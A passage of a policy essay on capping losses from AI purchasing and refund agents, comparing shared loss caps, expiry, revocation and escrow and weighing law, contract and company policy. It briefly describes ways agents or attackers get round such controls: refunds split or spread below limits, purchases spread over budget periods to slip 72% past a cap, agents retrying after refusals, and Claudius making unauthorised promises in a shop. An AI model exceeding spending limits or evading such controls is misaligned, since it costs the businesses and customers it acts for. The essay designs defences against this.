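The design's reserve does not cap the total paid out in small refunds, which matters for customer service. The design sorts actions into seven classes and approves three of them in advance, without drawing on the reserve. One of these is small payments, including coupons, store credit and refunds below a set limit. The software is meant to detect when an agent has split one large refund into five, but 30,000 genuine refunds of $40 to different customers would cost $1.2 million and use none of the reserve. A company could fix this by deducting the face value of each small refund from the reserve.

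Promises are handled better, because an email to a customer is classed as a commitment to an outsider, and the safe alternative is to pass it to a person. This would have caught many of the promises Claudius made in Anthropic's shop, but a business that sends thousands of messages a day couldn't have staff review every message it had no budget for.

Tests of the framework covered database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to let through half of the agents' authority to act differed 22-fold across these settings, so a company can't copy another's budget. In a live test, three AI models proposed changes to a real database, and none caused a loss when the budget was low, partly because a low budget blocks most risky actions. The models also differed in how many more attempts they made after a refusal, so the same budget may run out sooner if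 a company changes its agents' model.

### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date limits how long a commitment can last. It works well for credentials, because the possible loss grows the longer a credential stays valid. Shortening the life of the wholesaler's payment token from a year to a month lowers the most a thief could spend from $2.4 million to $200,000.

An expiry date limits exposure much less for a standing order. If all 50 orders lapse on 31 March and the price alert arrives on 10 February, the expiry date makes no difference. It can even do harm if the system renews the order automatically, because staff may believe that somebody reviews it each time.

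The permissions in *Insuring Every Action* expire in a more useful way because each one covers a single action and becomes invalid if the relevant facts have changed since the software issued it. For example, an agent with permission to restock a product has to ask again if another agent restocks it first. The agent also never holds the company's real passwords or payment details, so there is less for a thief to steal.

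Revocation depends on somebody reacting in time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an automatic switch that stopped all agents once losses reached the tolerance. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When information arrived 50 time steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with no shared control. By the time a loss is visible, the agents have already made the purchases that caused it.

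People react more slowly than an automatic switch and can make things worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the problem, its staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The differences between these controls are easiest to see if the price alert reaches all 50 of the wholesaler's agents at once and each tries to buy $50,000 of stock:

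| Control | Orders that go ahead | Cash the wholesaler pays |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 limit per purchase | 50 | $2.5 million |
| Expiry on 31 March, alert on 10 February | 50 | $2.5 million |
| Revocation that takes five minutes, when agents buy within one | 50 | $2.5 million |
| Escrow until delivery | 50 | $2.5 million, once the goods arrive |
| Shared cap of $250,000 on losses, at 75% recovery | 9 | $450,000 |
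| Shared cap of $250,000 on cash | 5 | $250,000 |

Only the shared caps reduce the total. The other controls are still worth having, since a cap doesn't stop a thief from reading customer records or make a dishonest supplier deliver.

### Who should set the cap?

Brokers must set their customers' limits themselves. Before 2010, some relied on customers to run the controls on their own trading, and the SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself". A broker may use software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. But only the broker's own staff may change the limits, because the broker is responsible for every order sent in its name.

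The same reasoning suggests that whoever bears the loss should control the cap. For the wholesaler's purchasing agents, that is the wholesaler, whose board should choose the amount, much as a bank's board has to approve a larger net debit cap. The agents' vendor can supply the software but shouldn't be able to raise the cap, especially if it earns a fee on each purchase. An agent shouldn't be able to raise it either, so an instruction in its prompt to stay below $250,000 doesn't count as a cap.

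Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a business's tolerance for loss doesn't translate directly into a budget. The board might say it can afford to lose $250,000, but somebody still has to decide on recovery rates, how often the budget renews, and who may approve exceptions. In one test, an attacker who spread purchases over three periods got 72% of them through because the budget reset each period. Spending under a daily limit should therefore also count toward a monthly or yearly limit.

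Most individual users won't calculate a budget, as the unlimited approvals on Ethereum suggest. The company that provides an agent should therefore set a modest limit by default and let the user raise it, rather than leave the budget optional, as Google's payment protocol does.

### Law, contract or company policy?

Company policy is the quickest option, and it is enough when the company would bear the whole loss. The wholesaler doesn't need anyone's permission to make its purchasing system refuse orders above a set total, and avoiding a $625,000 loss should be reason enough to do so.

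A contract makes more sense when the loss could fall on someone the company deals with. A bank that lends to the wholesaler, or an insurer that covers the wholesaler's agents, can require a cap and ask for evidence that the cap works. Suppliers that offer credit could do the same, although a small supplier may not have the bargaining power. A contract can also state that orders above a certain total aren't binding, which would protect the wholesaler if an agent got around the cap.

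The case for a law is strongest when the loss would fall on people who have no contract with the company. Knight's faulty orders moved some share prices by more than 10%, and other investors traded at those prices. Similarly, the 200 wholesalers in the earlier example could together send suppliers $500 million of orders. A loss cap of $250,000 each would reduce that total to about $90 million, but no single wholesaler has much reason to adopt a cap just to reduce the total.

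The Market Access Rule is a reasonable model because it requires a limit without fixing the amount. Brokers choose limits that suit their customers, and the SEC expects them to document and review their choices. A single legal maximum for all agents would be too high for a corner shop and too low for an airline. A law could also exempt companies whose agents can commit only small sums, since the software and the price list cost money to maintain.

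But a legal requirement doesn't guarantee a working cap. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the failure. Knight's compliance staff had listed the company's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the company satisfied the rule, but they never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Five months before the loss, the chief executive certified that Knight had processes to comply. In 2026 FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, still reports finding firms without reasonable limits (*Market Access Rule*).

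A law for agents could require a practical test as well as a certificate. Once a year, the company's agents would try to exceed the cap through their combined orders from a test supplier, and an outside auditor would check that the system stopped them. Knight's $2 million limit would have failed this test.
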